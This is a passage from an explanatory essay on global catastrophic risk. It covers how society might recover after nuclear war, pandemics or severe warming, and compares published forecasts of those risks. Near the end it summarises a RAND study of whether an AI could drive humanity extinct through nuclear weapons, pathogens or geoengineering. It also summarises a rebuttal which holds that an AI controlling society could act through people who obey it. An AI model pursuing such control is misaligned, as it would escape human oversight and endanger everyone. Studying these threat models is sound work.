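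Conservation biologists often use a higher figure. Traill and colleagues (2007) collected published estimates for 212 species and found a median of about 4,200 individuals, which allows for bad years and accidents over many generations as well as inbreeding. Rodriguez expects far more people than this, tens of thousands, to remain in her worst case, but they would also need to live close enough together to find partners. If 800,000 people lived in bands of ten spread evenly over the world's land, each band would have to search an area about the size of Oxfordshire to find another. Roads, rivers and abandoned cities would bring them together sooner, unless fear of infection kept them apart.

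A population large enough to reproduce could still be much too small to run an industrial economy. In 80,000 Hours' interview collection *Rebuilding after apocalypse* (2025), the writer Zach Weinersmith discusses how many people a Mars settlement would need to manage without supplies from Earth. The lowest estimate he found was 100,000, which assumed great advances in robotics, and his own was about a million or more. Survivors on Earth would need fewer people because they would have air, soil and scrap, but probably still many times the number needed to reproduce.

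### Islands as refuges

Some countries might escape collapse. Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson, two New Zealand researchers, looked for island nations that could feed themselves through a severe nuclear winter and might later help to restart industry elsewhere. According to the Jerusalem Post, the strongest candidates are New Zealand, Australia, the Solomon Islands, Iceland and Vanuatu. Australia and New Zealand together have about 33 million people, with universities, mines and working governments. If they avoided collapse, recovery would start from an existing industrial society.

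Food alone would not secure this. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* lists a study of how heavily one island nation's farms depend on imported fuel. New Zealand closed its only oil refinery in 2022 and now imports all its petrol and diesel. In *New Zealand island nations could produce enough food in nuclear winter* (2023), a University of Otago news release, the researchers said they knew of no plan for this kind of catastrophe and no decision about who would get rations first.

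Past disasters are only a mild test of recovery. *Impact of the Tambora volcanic eruption of 1815 on islands*, by Wilson, Valler and colleagues, examined how 31 large islands fared after the biggest eruption on record. That eruption cooled the world by perhaps half a degree for a year or two, whereas the worst nuclear winter models show a drop of 8 to 10 °C.

Refuges would also concentrate the risk. If nearly all survivors lived in one region, a single epidemic or war could reach most of them. Rodriguez's calculation, which assumes many independent groups, would then no longer apply.

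### The first years: stocks and salvage

The fewer people survive, the longer the remaining food would last. World food stocks would feed everyone for about nine months, so in principle they would feed a tenth of the population, or 800 million people, for seven and a half years. Rodriguez assumes that a nuclear war would destroy 55% of supplies, because about that share of people live in countries that have nuclear weapons or are allied with a country that does. The rest would feed the 800 million for about three years and five months.

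This overstates how long stored food would last in a nuclear winter. Most deaths would come from hunger, so people would eat much of the food before the population had fallen by 90%. Stocks would last far longer after a sudden epidemic, because its victims would die before eating much of the grain. In either case, many survivors would be far from the stores, and some of the food would spoil. Rodriguez calls her estimates very rough and expects violent competition for supplies.

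Petrol keeps for around five years, diesel for ten, and most medicines for between one and ten. Vehicles, tools and generators would last longer, and people can improvise with them. During the Bosnian war in the 1990s, civilians built river-powered floating generators from car alternators.

Survivors would have to use this period to learn how to feed themselves, which even capable people can fail to do. More than 100 men of the Franklin expedition died in the Canadian Arctic in the 1840s, in a region where Inuit hunters lived well. Other explorers starved in Australia because they did not know how to prepare a local plant safely. Rodriguez checked whether a popular survival handbook would have helped such expeditions and found nearly all the missing knowledge in it, though following the instructions while hungry would be harder than reading them.

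### Returning to farming and rebuilding government

Many people already know how to farm without much industry. Rodriguez estimates that there are 1 to 2 billion subsistence farmers and thinks at least 10% of them, or at least 100 million people, could carry on after a collapse. Traditional farming might support as many as 3 billion people. Hunting and gathering might support about 10 million, though one estimate is about 100 million.

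These figures make her forecast for the 50% case look too pessimistic. She expects that if civilisation collapsed, the number of survivors would fall from 4 billion to no more than 100 million, even though the fields would be undamaged. Carl Shulman, a researcher who commented on her article, argued that industrial food, water and power would not fail in such a pandemic. Half the people would need half the food, and survivors could keep the best half of the farmland, oil wells and power stations running. Farming is only about 5% of the world economy, so there would be plenty of workers to spare.

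Another commenter replied that in a pandemic that seemed likely to kill half of humanity, frightened workers would stay at home and soldiers could not replace them. Modern crop varieties might also yield less than old ones without fertiliser, and nobody has stocks of hand tools and animal carts for billions of people. Shulman's argument is stronger for the years after the epidemic, but the reply is stronger while it is spreading, when a few months without power or deliveries could kill many people in cities.

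According to Rodriguez's later draft on rebuilding industry, one farm worker using crop rotation, manure and horse-drawn machinery could feed about five other people. That would free most people to become smiths, teachers, doctors and officials, so a government could again collect taxes and pay for services.

Research on ordinary disasters finds that people mostly help one another. Athena Aktipis, who studies cooperation, told 80,000 Hours that in almost a dozen small-scale societies, people give to neighbours in need without expecting repayment. But survivors of a global collapse, unlike most earthquake survivors, could not expect help from outside. Rodriguez expects fighting to subside once there is enough for everyone still alive. One of her readers objected that revenge and leaders' ambition also start wars, and that both would be common in a world where billions had just died.

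Without fast communications, large countries could break up into smaller states, since governments struggle to control places that messages take weeks to reach. One region might then recover while the next did not.

### How long the population would take to regrow

A population that grows at a constant rate g each year takes this many years to multiply by a factor F:

years = ln(F) / ln(1 + g)

The population must grow tenfold to return from 800 million to 8 billion. At 1% a year, this takes about 231 years (ln(10) / ln(1.01) = 2.303 / 0.00995).

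| Share killed | 0.1% a year | 0.4% a year | 1% a year | 2.2% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 690 years | 170 years | 70 years | 32 years |
| 90% | 2,300 years | 580 years | 231 years | 106 years |
| 99.99% | 9,200 years | 2,300 years | 930 years | 420 years |

The fastest rate, 2.2%, is the world's peak in the 1960s, when vaccines and antibiotics had cut deaths but birth rates were still high. In 80,000 Hours' interview, Rodriguez describes 1% as the rate of farming societies. That is too fast as a general rule, because the world's population grew by less than 0.1% a year on average between the time of the Roman Empire and 1700. Farmers with plenty of empty land and some protection from disease can grow in number much faster, as the settlers of colonial North America did. Survivors who understood hygiene and had more land than they could use might therefore reach 1%, but that would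 not be the default outcome.

Low birth rates could also hold growth back. Women in most countries now have too few children to replace the population, and nobody knows whether that would change after a collapse. However, industry could recover without 8 billion people. The world had about 800 million in the middle of the 18th century, when the industrial revolution was beginning, and about 4 billion in 1974.

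### Europe after the Black Death

The Black Death is the best-documented case of societies that kept functioning after losing about half their people. According to A Happier World, a video channel that has summarised the philosopher William MacAskill's work on collapse, the plague did little to slow technological progress.

Europe took roughly 150 to 200 years to regain the population it had before the Black Death. If it lost half its people, that implies average growth of about 0.4% a year. At 1%, recovery would have taken 70 years. England had nearly 5 million people before the plague and did not have as many again until the 17th century. Recovery was slow mainly because the plague kept returning, beginning with a second wave in the early 1360s.

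Living standards recovered much sooner, because the survivors had more land each and employers had to compete for workers. Rodriguez reports that survivors may have had up to twice the resources they had before. How long this lasted is disputed, but the economic historian Gregory Clark, whom she cites, found that the gains had faded within a century. A modern pandemic might not leave survivors richer, because an office or a chip factory is worth little without specialised staff and suppliers.

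### Rebuilding after 1945

Physical destruction can be repaired quickly when people, skills and help are available. In Hiroshima, some trams were running again three days after the bomb, and about ten years later the city had as many people as before the attack.

Whole countries rebuilt at a similar speed. Germany lost perhaps a tenth of its people in the war, and Japan about 4%. Industrial output in the western part of Germany was about a third of its 1936 level in 1946, but had passed that level by 1950. Japan's income per person returned to its mid-1930s level in about 1953. Both countries then grew far richer than they had ever been.

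Bombing had damaged these economies less than the ruined streets made it seem. Germany had built so many factories during the war that it still had more industrial equipment in 1945 than before the war. Engineers, managers and skilled workers returned to their jobs, and millions of German refugees from the east added to the workforce.

Both countries also had outside help, which limits the analogy further. The United States, whose cities had not been bombed, made about half of the world's manufactured goods in 1945. It sent both countries food when people were close to starving, then money and materials, and it bought their goods. Hiroshima could draw on the rest of Japan. After a full-scale war between the United States and Russia, some of the main suppliers would be in ruins, and most other countries would be short of food. The post-war recoveries are therefore a good guide to what might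 follow a regional war that produced little smoke, but a poor guide to what might follow the loss of 90% of humanity.

The Americas recovered much more slowly from the losses that followed 1492. Their population probably did not return to its earlier level until the middle of the 19th century, some 350 years later. Immigration from Europe and the forced transport of enslaved Africans accounted for much of the increase. Conquest also permanently replaced the old states, so the earlier societies mostly did not recover even though the population did.

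### Whether industry would return

Farming began independently in several parts of the world within a few thousand years of the end of the last ice age, which suggests that people would rediscover it if they lost it. The philosopher Toby Ord makes a similar point about civilisation, which arose more than five times in separate places. By contrast, ACOUP's *Why No Roman Industrial Revolution?* (2022), a history blog article, notes that there has been only one independent industrial revolution, which depended on coal, steam engines and textiles.

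Industrialisation began independently only once, in Britain. This may be because industry is hard to invent, or because it spread from Britain before anyone else could invent it separately. Song dynasty China had blast furnaces, printing and water-powered textile machinery centuries before Britain industrialised. Scholars disagree about whether Song China or the Roman Empire came close to an industrial revolution.

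To quantify this uncertainty, Rodriguez assumed that the right conditions turn up at random, on average once in 10,000 years of settled farming. This gives a 90% range of 500 to 30,000 years for the wait. If Britain was a lucky early case, the average wait would be about 90,000 years. She then estimated how much faster a second attempt would go.

| Factor | Effect on speed |
|---|---|
| Less natural wealth, but more leftover equipment | × 0.5 to 1.5 |
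| Surviving knowledge | × 1.1 to 2 |
| Faster population growth | × 1.1 to 3 |
| Surviving institutions and values | × 5 to 10 |
| Possible distrust of technology | × 0.9 to 1 |
| All together | × 3 to 90 |

Dividing by these factors gives 100 to 3,700 years if Britain's timing was typical and 1,000 to 33,000 years if it was lucky. Rodriguez calls the factor for institutions very speculative, and without it the first range becomes about 1,100 to 18,000 years. Her calculation starts from a world that has lost both industry and settled farming, though she expects farming to return within years. If an industrial country survived, or if people kept enough skills to repair what they had, recovery could take only decades.

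Rodriguez put the chance of an eventual return to industry at 97% to 99.99% by comparing these waiting times with the natural rate of extinction. Her estimate leaves out wars and other human-made dangers on the way. She wrote the draft in 2019 and 2020 and published it more than two years later, warning that parts were probably wrong and that she had become more pessimistic. Ord reports that people who have thought about the question put the chance of recovery anywhere from about 10% to 99.9%. The range is this wide mostly because there is so little evidence.

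### Fuel and metals

Britain industrialised with coal that lay close to the surface, and people have since used up much of the fuel that was easiest to reach. Lewis Dartnell, author of a book on rebuilding civilisation, thinks survivors would struggle to get much oil. Coal is a smaller problem because a great deal remains that people could dig from open pits. In 2018 one surface mine in the United States produced about 100 million tons, around twice Britain's output in 1850. Rodriguez cites the mine to argue that a shortage of fuel would not prevent recovery. But the mine uses enormous machines, and survivors on other continents would need their own deposits or long-distance trade.

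The answer also depends on when the collapse happens, because the easy coal might be gone too after another century or two of mining. MacAskill sees this as another reason to stop burning fossil fuels soon, so that some remain for people who might need them to rebuild.

Dartnell has also asked whether a society could industrialise without any fossil fuel. The Long Now Foundation's *How hard would it be to restart civilization from scratch* quotes his answer: "maybe – but it would be extremely difficult". Electricity from wind and water would help, since a generator needs little more than magnets and copper wire. Smelting metal and making glass, cement or fertiliser also take great heat, which people could get from charcoal, as Brazil already does to make some of its steel. Forests would spread over abandoned farmland within a decade or two, so charcoal would be plentiful at first. As the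 population grew, farms and forests would compete for land, as they did in Elizabethan England.

Renewable energy on this scale would support a smaller or poorer society than today's. A traditional windmill that researchers fitted with a generator produced a little over 50,000 kWh in a year. The average European uses about 40,000 kWh of energy a year in all forms, so matching that would take almost one such windmill per person. Early industrial Britain used far less energy per person than Europeans do now, and a recovering country could begin at that level.

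Metals are an easier case. Miners have taken much of the richest ore, but the metal is still in buildings, cars and machines, often purer than it was in the ground. Survivors could melt it down with charcoal, and hobbyists have built complete metalworking shops from clay, sand, charcoal and scrap. Salvaged parts would also save time. The first accurate metal screws took two or three centuries of small improvements to develop, but survivors could copy one they found. Much of the exposed steel would eventually rust away, so scrap would help most in the first generations.

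Other materials have no such obvious substitute. People have already dug out most of the easily reached volcanic sulphur, which the chemical industry needs, so survivors would have to extract it from other minerals. Rodriguez believes mineral phosphorus for fertiliser would last for centuries, but survivors would still need mines and ships to supply it.

### Knowledge

People have lost useful skills before. Islanders in the Torres group, in what is now Vanuatu, forgot how to build seagoing canoes. Europeans largely stopped making concrete after the Romans and did not master it again until the 19th century, although the Pantheon was still standing. Small populations are especially likely to lose skills, because each generation has only a few experts to learn from and few pupils good enough to surpass them.

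The main reply is that modern knowledge is in print. The world has about 2.6 million libraries. Rodriguez counts some 700,000 of them in countries with neither nuclear weapons nor nuclear-armed allies. About 80,000 are in countries with very dry regions, where books could last for centuries. After the Second World War, Harvard's president asked his chief librarian about burying microfilm copies of the most important works. The librarian planned for 500,000 volumes, but they dropped the idea, partly because university towns seemed likely to escape attack.

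Books would preserve some of the most valuable ideas. Anyone who reads that germs cause disease can boil water and wash their hands, and people can treat dehydration from diarrhoea with clean water, sugar and salt. Such simple measures account for much of the rise in life expectancy since 1800. Complex technology would be harder to recover from books. When the designer Thomas Thwaites built a toaster from raw materials, smelting the ore himself, it worked for about thirty seconds. Modern factories would also need the kind of tacit knowledge whose absence slowed past weapons programmes.

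Books are therefore strong evidence that survivors could regain 19th-century medicine and farming, but weaker evidence that they could soon make computer chips. Books would save the most time if some of the people who had run the old systems were still alive to explain how they worked. Delay would slow recovery, because after about a human lifetime survivors would be relying almost entirely on paper and ruins.

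### Further wars and worse politics

A society could regain its industry and still be much worse than the one before it. *Irrecoverable collapse*, an online discussion, raises the possibility of a global totalitarian state or of worse values shaping future AI. One contributor replies that any world government would need advanced technology and organisation, so it could appear only after a large recovery. A totalitarian state would count as an existential catastrophe only if it became permanent.

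David Denkenberger, who studies food for disasters, suggests that recovery could also fail because a brutal collapse might favour people who trust nobody outside their family, while large economies need trust between strangers. He considers this possible but is fairly optimistic about recovery. He also mentions the possibility of a disease wiping out the grass family, which includes wheat, rice and maize and has fed most civilisations. He gives South America, where people relied on potatoes, as an exception.

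Old weapons may be the more immediate problem. Survivors might regain the ability to use nuclear warheads before they had restored treaties or stable governments. Rodriguez doubts that people who could barely feed themselves would be able to use them, but a reader pointed out that this would prevent their use only until recovery was under way. A partial collapse could be more dangerous in this respect than a total one, because some governments would still have working missiles.

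### Recovery after a war, a pandemic and warming

After a pandemic, survivors would have more buildings, machines and farmland per person than before. Recovery would depend on keeping enough skilled people in each essential job and on whether the disease came back, as plague did.

After a nuclear war, the countries that fought it would need new equipment from outside, and harvests elsewhere would be poor until the cold faded. Farmers in the south could then help to resettle the north. Refuges matter most after a war because a country that gets through about ten years would then have a climate much like today's. But most simulations stop after 15 to 20 years, so any longer-lasting effects on the oceans and wildlife are little studied.

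After severe warming, the climate would not return to normal in the same way, since a collapsed society could not remove carbon dioxide from the air on a large scale. Rodriguez became more pessimistic mainly for this reason, as agriculture might be much harder than it was for the first farmers, who had an unusually stable climate. Survivors could move towards the poles, and the environmental writer Mark Lynas thinks people could grow crops in the Arctic even after 6 °C of warming. But those regions have less farmland, often with poor soil, and would support far fewer people.

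The most likely way to reach extreme warming is by burning much of the remaining coal, which would also make the fuel problem worse. If a war or pandemic then caused a collapse, survivors would have to industrialise again in a hotter climate with less fuel, and any coal they burned would add to the warming.

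## The three risks compared in deaths, likelihood and duration

Nuclear war, pandemics and severe warming differ most in how quickly they kill and how long the damage lasts.

| | Nuclear war | Pandemic | Severe warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Millions dead within hours; famine worst from the second year | Months to spread worldwide, often in several waves | Decades to centuries |
| Reach | Explosions in the countries at war; lost harvests and trade almost everywhere | Almost everywhere | Everywhere, but worst in hot and poor countries |
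| Plausible death toll | 27 to 125 million directly (India and Pakistan) | 1 to 25 million | 9 to 83 million by 2100 from higher temperatures |
| Extreme death toll | 5 billion or more, mostly from famine | 830 million or more | Billions, but nobody has calculated how |
| Duration | About ten years of cold | Two or three years, though plague kept returning for centuries | Many centuries |
| Reversibility | The climate recovers by itself; ruined cities and industry need outside help | Buildings and machines survive; the population regrows over decades or centuries | Temperatures stay high unless people remove carbon dioxide; ice sheets may not regrow |
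| Quality of evidence | Good on blast, disputed on smoke, poor on likelihood | Fair for natural pandemics, very thin for deliberate ones | Good on temperature, poor on deaths |

The extreme death tolls for nuclear war depend on disputed estimates of soot, and those for pandemics depend on a power law extrapolated far beyond past epidemics. No calculation supports the extreme death tolls for warming.

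How quickly people die also matters. If warming killed 83 million people over 80 years, it would add about 1 million deaths a year to the roughly 60 million that now occur. A war that killed 83 million people in a week would raise that week's deaths to about seventy times the normal number, and hospitals and governments would have no time to adjust.

### Estimates from 2008 and 2020

Sandberg and Bostrom's *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (2008) collected best guesses from people attending an Oxford conference on these risks. For each hazard, respondents estimated the chance that, before 2100, it would kill at least 1 million people, kill at least 1 billion people or cause human extinction. The median estimates were 30%, 10% and 1% for nuclear war; 60%, 5% and 0.05% for a natural pandemic; and 30%, 10% and 2% for an engineered pandemic. Respondents therefore thought a natural pandemic was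 the most likely of these three hazards to kill a million people but the least likely to cause extinction.

Only one of these events has happened so far. COVID-19 passed a million deaths in 2020, twelve years into the 92-year forecast period. That fits a forecast of 60%, but it is little evidence about the rarer outcomes. Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". They left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, so the medians could be too high. Their questionnaire had no entry for climate change, though several respondents added it themselves.

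The median respondent put extinction from any cause at 19%. Ord's total in *The precipice* is similar, at 1 in 6 over the century to 2120, but it covers every kind of existential catastrophe, not only extinction. He put engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, nuclear war and climate change at 1 in 1,000 each, and natural pandemics at 1 in 10,000. Most of his total came from artificial intelligence (AI), at 1 in 10.

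These estimates are one person's judgements. Ord wrote that they were meant "to show the right order of magnitude", in a passage reproduced in the dataset *xrisk questions*. They assume that people will take the risks more seriously in future, so Ord would put the total higher if nobody did.

### The 2022 forecasting tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is the largest exercise of its kind. From June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts made their own forecasts, discussed them in teams and tried to persuade one another. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 yet, so the organisers rewarded participants for predicting the other experts' and superforecasters' answers, and gave prizes for good written arguments.

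The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death, within five years, of more than 10% of the people alive at the start of that period, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert saw a 20% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* points out that hardly any past event has killed 10% of humanity within five years, and even the Black Death took about seven years.

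Experts and superforecasters came closest to agreeing on nuclear war. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?*, the median nuclear expert put the probability of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 8%, and the median superforecaster put it at 4%. The institute reports that superforecasters gave pandemics a lower probability of about 1.8%, with 1% for natural pathogens and 0.8% for engineered ones.

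The pandemic figures come from a weaker process. The Forecasting Research Institute's funders feared that debating dangerous pathogens would spread dangerous ideas, so participants answered those questions privately, before and after the tournament, without discussing them. The Institute classed 14 participants as experts on biological risk. Eight of them were graduate students, and only seven answered the second survey.

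The table compares estimates of the worst outcomes. The pandemic column combines natural and engineered pathogens.

| Source | Outcome and period | Nuclear war | Pandemic | Warming | Any cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom | Extinction by 2100 | 1% | 2% | not asked | 19% |
| Ord | Existential catastrophe by 2120 | 0.1% | 3.3% | 0.1% | 17% |
| Tournament experts | Fewer than 5,000 people left by 2100 | 0.55% | 1% | not asked | 6% |
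| Tournament superforecasters | Fewer than 5,000 people left by 2100 | 0.074% | 0.012% | not asked | 1% |

The estimates for nuclear war differ by a factor of 14 and those for pandemics by a factor of about 280. Ord counts more outcomes over a longer period, but this explains only part of the differences, because the nuclear experts gave extinction alone a higher chance than Ord gave all kinds of existential catastrophe from nuclear war combined.

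Nuclear experts' median estimate of the chance of a nuclear catastrophe was twice that of superforecasters, but their estimate of the chance of extinction was more than seven times as high. Dividing each group's extinction estimate by its catastrophe estimate suggests, roughly, that superforecasters expected about 1 in 54 nuclear catastrophes to end in extinction, and nuclear experts about 1 in 15. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that the two groups may have disagreed less about the chance of war than about the severity of nuclear winter. Some participants thought that even a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic winter, while others doubted that a global war would. Participants who thought extinction unlikely pointed out that most targets are in the Northern Hemisphere and that some people live in places nobody would attack.

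Several teams began with the historical record of natural pandemics. They most often estimated a 0.3% to 0.35% yearly chance that a disease would kill more than 1% of humanity within five years, which comes to 20–24% by 2100. Most participants then gave lower figures because they thought vaccines, antibiotics and better general health had reduced the danger. Superforecasters put the chance that a natural pandemic kills 10% of humanity by 2100 at 1%, well below the roughly 5% implied by the power law that Marani and colleagues fitted to past epidemics. The power law probably overstates the risk, but by how much is a matter of judgement.

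Such figures are unsteady. The tournament's superforecasters gave a 1.83% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10% of humanity by 2050. A separate panel of superforecasters in 2024 gave only a 1% chance of more than 10 million nuclear deaths by 2045, although that toll is about eighty times smaller and must be at least as likely over the same period. When the forecasts are converted to annual rates, the larger toll still comes out slightly more probable. A twofold difference between two such forecasts may therefore reflect only who took part.

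### Forecasts from 2024 and 2026

Samotsvety (2024), a group of forecasters with a strong record in prediction contests, used a much lower threshold. Its members estimated the chance of more than 1 million direct deaths in any single year of the next ten.

| Cause | Chance over ten years | Range among forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| War of any kind | 23% | 18–40% |
| Natural pandemic | 22% | 10–30% |
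| Something not on the list | 21% | 15–30% |
| Climate change | 2.5% | 1–5% |
| Biological weapons | 2.2% | 2–2.5% |

War and natural pandemics have equal estimates here. The climate change figure is low largely because of the question's threshold and short period. The WHO expects warming to cause about 250,000 additional deaths a year by mid-century, a quarter of what the question required. Deaths are also hard to attribute to climate change. Only three members of the group gave a climate estimate. The narrow range for biological weapons also comes from just three people, so their agreement doesn't show that the answer is well known.

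The Forecasting Research Institute has since updated its forecasts, focusing on AI. In May and June 2026 it asked AI experts about the same kind of catastrophe as in the tournament. If AI advances rapidly by 2030, the median expert sees a 15% chance of such a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, and a 10% chance of one related to AI. If AI advances slowly, the chance of one related to AI falls to 2%.

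These estimates don't update the 20% that experts gave in 2022, because the panel was different and the 15% applies only if progress is rapid. They also don't make AI a separate hazard from the other three. Some of the experts thought AI would play a part in almost any catastrophe, so a war or an epidemic that AI helped to cause could count as AI-related.

### RAND's two assessments

In *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) compared six hazards for the US government: nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, AI, supervolcanoes, and asteroids and comets. They chose not to focus on probabilities. They could give firm frequencies only for natural events in the geological or astronomical record, such as a volcanic supereruption about once in 15,000 years and an impact with worldwide effects about once in 10 million years. These hazards have the best evidence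 on frequency but are among the least likely to occur this century.

They found published estimates of the chance of nuclear war in the 21st century that ran from negligible to more than 80%. An 80% chance over a century is about 1.6% a year. They judged that a nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people directly and billions indirectly, and did not rule out extinction through ecological damage. They gave no overall figure for pandemics. They found strong evidence that natural outbreaks will become more frequent, but very little evidence for judging the risk from laboratory accidents or engineered pathogens.

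RAND thought that 2 °C of warming was likely and would be catastrophic in some places and regions but not for the whole world. It put the chance of more than 4 °C below 1%. That is reasonable for the next 30 years, the period Congress asked about, but looks too low for the century. Hausfather's models give about 3% by 2100 under current policies and more than 10% if governments abandon them. Pielke stresses that RAND did not identify climate change as an existential risk. But the law RAND worked under defines existential risk as a risk of human extinction, so the finding leaves open whether warming could cause a lasting collapse.

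Willis and colleagues concluded that global catastrophic risk has been rising and will probably keep rising over the next decade. The danger from asteroids and volcanoes should stay constant or fall, so the increase comes from hazards that people create or make worse.

In 2025 another RAND team, led by Michael Vermeer, examined whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear weapons, pathogens or geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate). As Vermeer describes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, the team started with the hypothesis that people are too numerous, adaptable and widely scattered for an AI to kill them all, then looked for a scenario that would disprove it.

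The researchers thought even using every nuclear warhead would probably leave survivors. They considered pathogens a greater danger, but a disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave about 800,000 alive. They could not rule out extinction through a pathogen or deliberate heating of the planet, though causing it either way would take a long time and great effort. ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* reports that Vermeer considers extinction by AI possible but highly unlikely, and wants stronger safety measures but no halt to research.

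The finding on nuclear weapons is also relevant to wars without AI. If an attacker trying to kill everyone would probably fail even with all the world's warheads, governments trying to win or survive a war would be even less likely to cause extinction. This supports a very low estimate of the probability of extinction by nuclear war.

Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* argues that the study used the wrong test. It says an AI that had taken control of society would not need a single decisive weapon, because it could act through people who obeyed it and would have no deadline. The objection holds if an AI could gain and keep that much control, but the article assumes this, and it is the step people disagree about most. The objection also gives no reason to raise the estimates for wars and pandemics that people start themselves.

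### Why the ranking depends on the question

Which of the three risks is greatest depends on whether we measure average deaths, the chance of collapse or the chance of extinction. Suppose, for illustration, that an epidemic with 100,000 deaths has a 0.3% chance of happening each year and a war with 2 billion deaths has a 0.1% chance. The epidemic is three times as likely, but it would kill an average of 300 people a year (0.003 × 100,000), while the war would kill an average of 2 million (0.001 × 2 billion), nearly 7,000 times as many.

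In the illustration, every epidemic is the same size. A real forecast of 0.3% a year covers all epidemics above the threshold, and a few could be far larger. If the average toll were 2.5 million, Righetti's central estimate for an epidemic started by a small group, the same 0.3% would mean an average of 7,500 deaths a year. That is 25 times as many, but still far below the figure for the war.

In published figures, the actual hazards are much closer together. Natural pandemics kill an average of 2.5 million people a year in the simulations by Madhav and colleagues. If any nuclear war severe enough to kill 10% of humanity killed 2 billion people, the superforecasters' 4% chance of such a war by 2100 would mean about 1 million deaths a year on average, and the experts' 8% about 2 million. Bressler's estimates for warming of 2.4 to 4.1 °C imply roughly 100,000 to 1 million deaths a year.

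Natural pandemics have the highest average death toll on these numbers, but the margin is too small to be sure of the order. If burning cities produced little smoke, hardly any nuclear war could kill 2 billion people, and the average for nuclear war would drop sharply. If warming led to famine or the failure of governments, the average for climate change could be much higher. The calculation also leaves out epidemics that people cause and nuclear wars that kill less than 10% of humanity.

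None of these surveys included a question about the chance of collapse. The chance that 10% of people die is a poor substitute, because a nuclear war with that toll would also wreck industry and perhaps several harvests, while a pandemic would leave them intact. Nuclear war is therefore probably the most likely of the three to cause a sudden global collapse. Warming is less likely to cause one by itself, but it could leave countries less able to withstand a war or an epidemic.

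Estimates of extinction risk rank the threats differently. Ord and the people at the 2008 conference thought engineered pandemics more likely to cause extinction than nuclear war, Ord by a factor of more than 30. Superforecasters thought extinction by nuclear war about six times as likely as extinction by any pathogen. In the tournament, the biological experts gave a higher risk for pathogens than the nuclear experts gave for nuclear war, but these estimates came from different groups of people. When the Institute pooled all its experts, the estimated risk was lower for pathogens than for nuclear war.

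ÓhÉigeartaigh's 2025 review, *Extinction of the human species*, offers a reason for this disagreement. Extinction would require an event that has been extremely rare or has never happened, so past experience can't resolve much of the disagreement. The evidence that humanity would survive a nuclear war is fairly strong, because even the worst famine estimate leaves more than a billion people alive and the cold would fade. The long survival of the species is good evidence that natural pandemics are very unlikely to cause extinction. People know least about engineered pathogens, so a risk estimate far above the others is defensible, but Ord's 1 in 30 and the superforecasters' 1 in 10,000 are both hard to test.

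### How much weight the estimates can bear

The panels are not representative, and the experts' median does not reflect the views of everyone who studies nuclear weapons or disease. The Institute acknowledges that it recruited some experts because of their interest in existential risk, and experts who join a long tournament on the subject may be more worried than their colleagues. According to readers who commented on the tournament's results, about 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of effective altruism, a movement that treats these risks as a priority, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Just over half of the experts dropped out before the end, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

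People also handle very small probabilities badly. In a public survey the Institute ran alongside the tournament, estimates of the probability of extinction were about a million times lower when people answered in odds, such as 1 in 10,000, than when they answered in percentages. One of the Institute's employees thought the effect would be smaller among the tournament's participants, who had more practice with numbers, but nobody had yet tested this. Even a much smaller effect would matter when comparing estimates of 0.074% and 0.55%.

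No track record could settle a gap like that either. Among many unrelated events, about 1 in 1,350 would happen if each had a 0.074% chance, and about 1 in 180 if each had a 0.55% chance. Checking which forecaster was better would take thousands of comparable questions, each with a clear answer within a few years.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) described this difficulty in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* before the tournament began. Forecasting contests work well when people soon learn whether they were right, but feedback about existential risk is slow, and there are few good proxies for the long-run outcome. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on them, and that accuracy was unrelated to people's views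 on long-term risk. The results so far therefore give no reason to favour either the lower or the higher estimates.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat a rule that predicted no change. The rule did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, but it would do just as well in every year before a catastrophe. It also fails when things change quickly. AI won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, although superforecasters had put the chance of this happening by 2025 at only 2.3%, and AI experts at 8.6%.

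Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group had much effect on the other's views, even after months of discussion. The researchers suggest that people look for evidence that confirms what they already think when results are unlikely to embarrass them soon. Some participants also said that written comments arrived too slowly. One recalled waiting more than a week for feedback and by then had forgotten the details of the argument.

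The reward for predicting other people's answers also has a weakness. Participants who did this best tended to give lower estimates of every risk, but that may not show that better judges worry less. Superforecasters did better only at predicting other superforecasters, and they may have known one another's opinions, because they are a fairly small group who have often discussed forecasts together.

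These are good reasons not to quote the figures to two decimal places, but weaker reasons to ignore them. A government that spends ten times as much on one hazard as on another has already made a judgement about their relative size, and a written forecast lets other people examine that judgement. A group's median forecast is also more reliable than most of its members' individual forecasts. On the questions with known answers, combining the forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over a typical individual.

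Forecasts are probably most useful for showing where forecasters disagree. The tournament pointed to nuclear winter as a main source of disagreement about extinction by nuclear war, and better data on how cities burn could narrow that disagreement, while more polling could not. Large differences between estimates are also more informative than small ones. The evidence supports the view that a natural pandemic is far less likely to end humanity than to kill a million people, but it does not justify giving a 1% risk from one hazard twice the attention of a 0.5% risk from another.

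### When one catastrophe leads to another

The estimates above mostly treat each hazard separately, but one catastrophe can make others more likely or more deadly. For example, typhus killed an estimated 2 to 3 million people in Russia during and after its civil war, when hunger and the movement of armies and refugees helped lice to spread it. After a nuclear war, survivors would be hungry and crowded together, many hospitals and laboratories would be gone, and countries that make vaccines might no longer be able to export them. An outbreak that health workers would normally contain could then spread widely.

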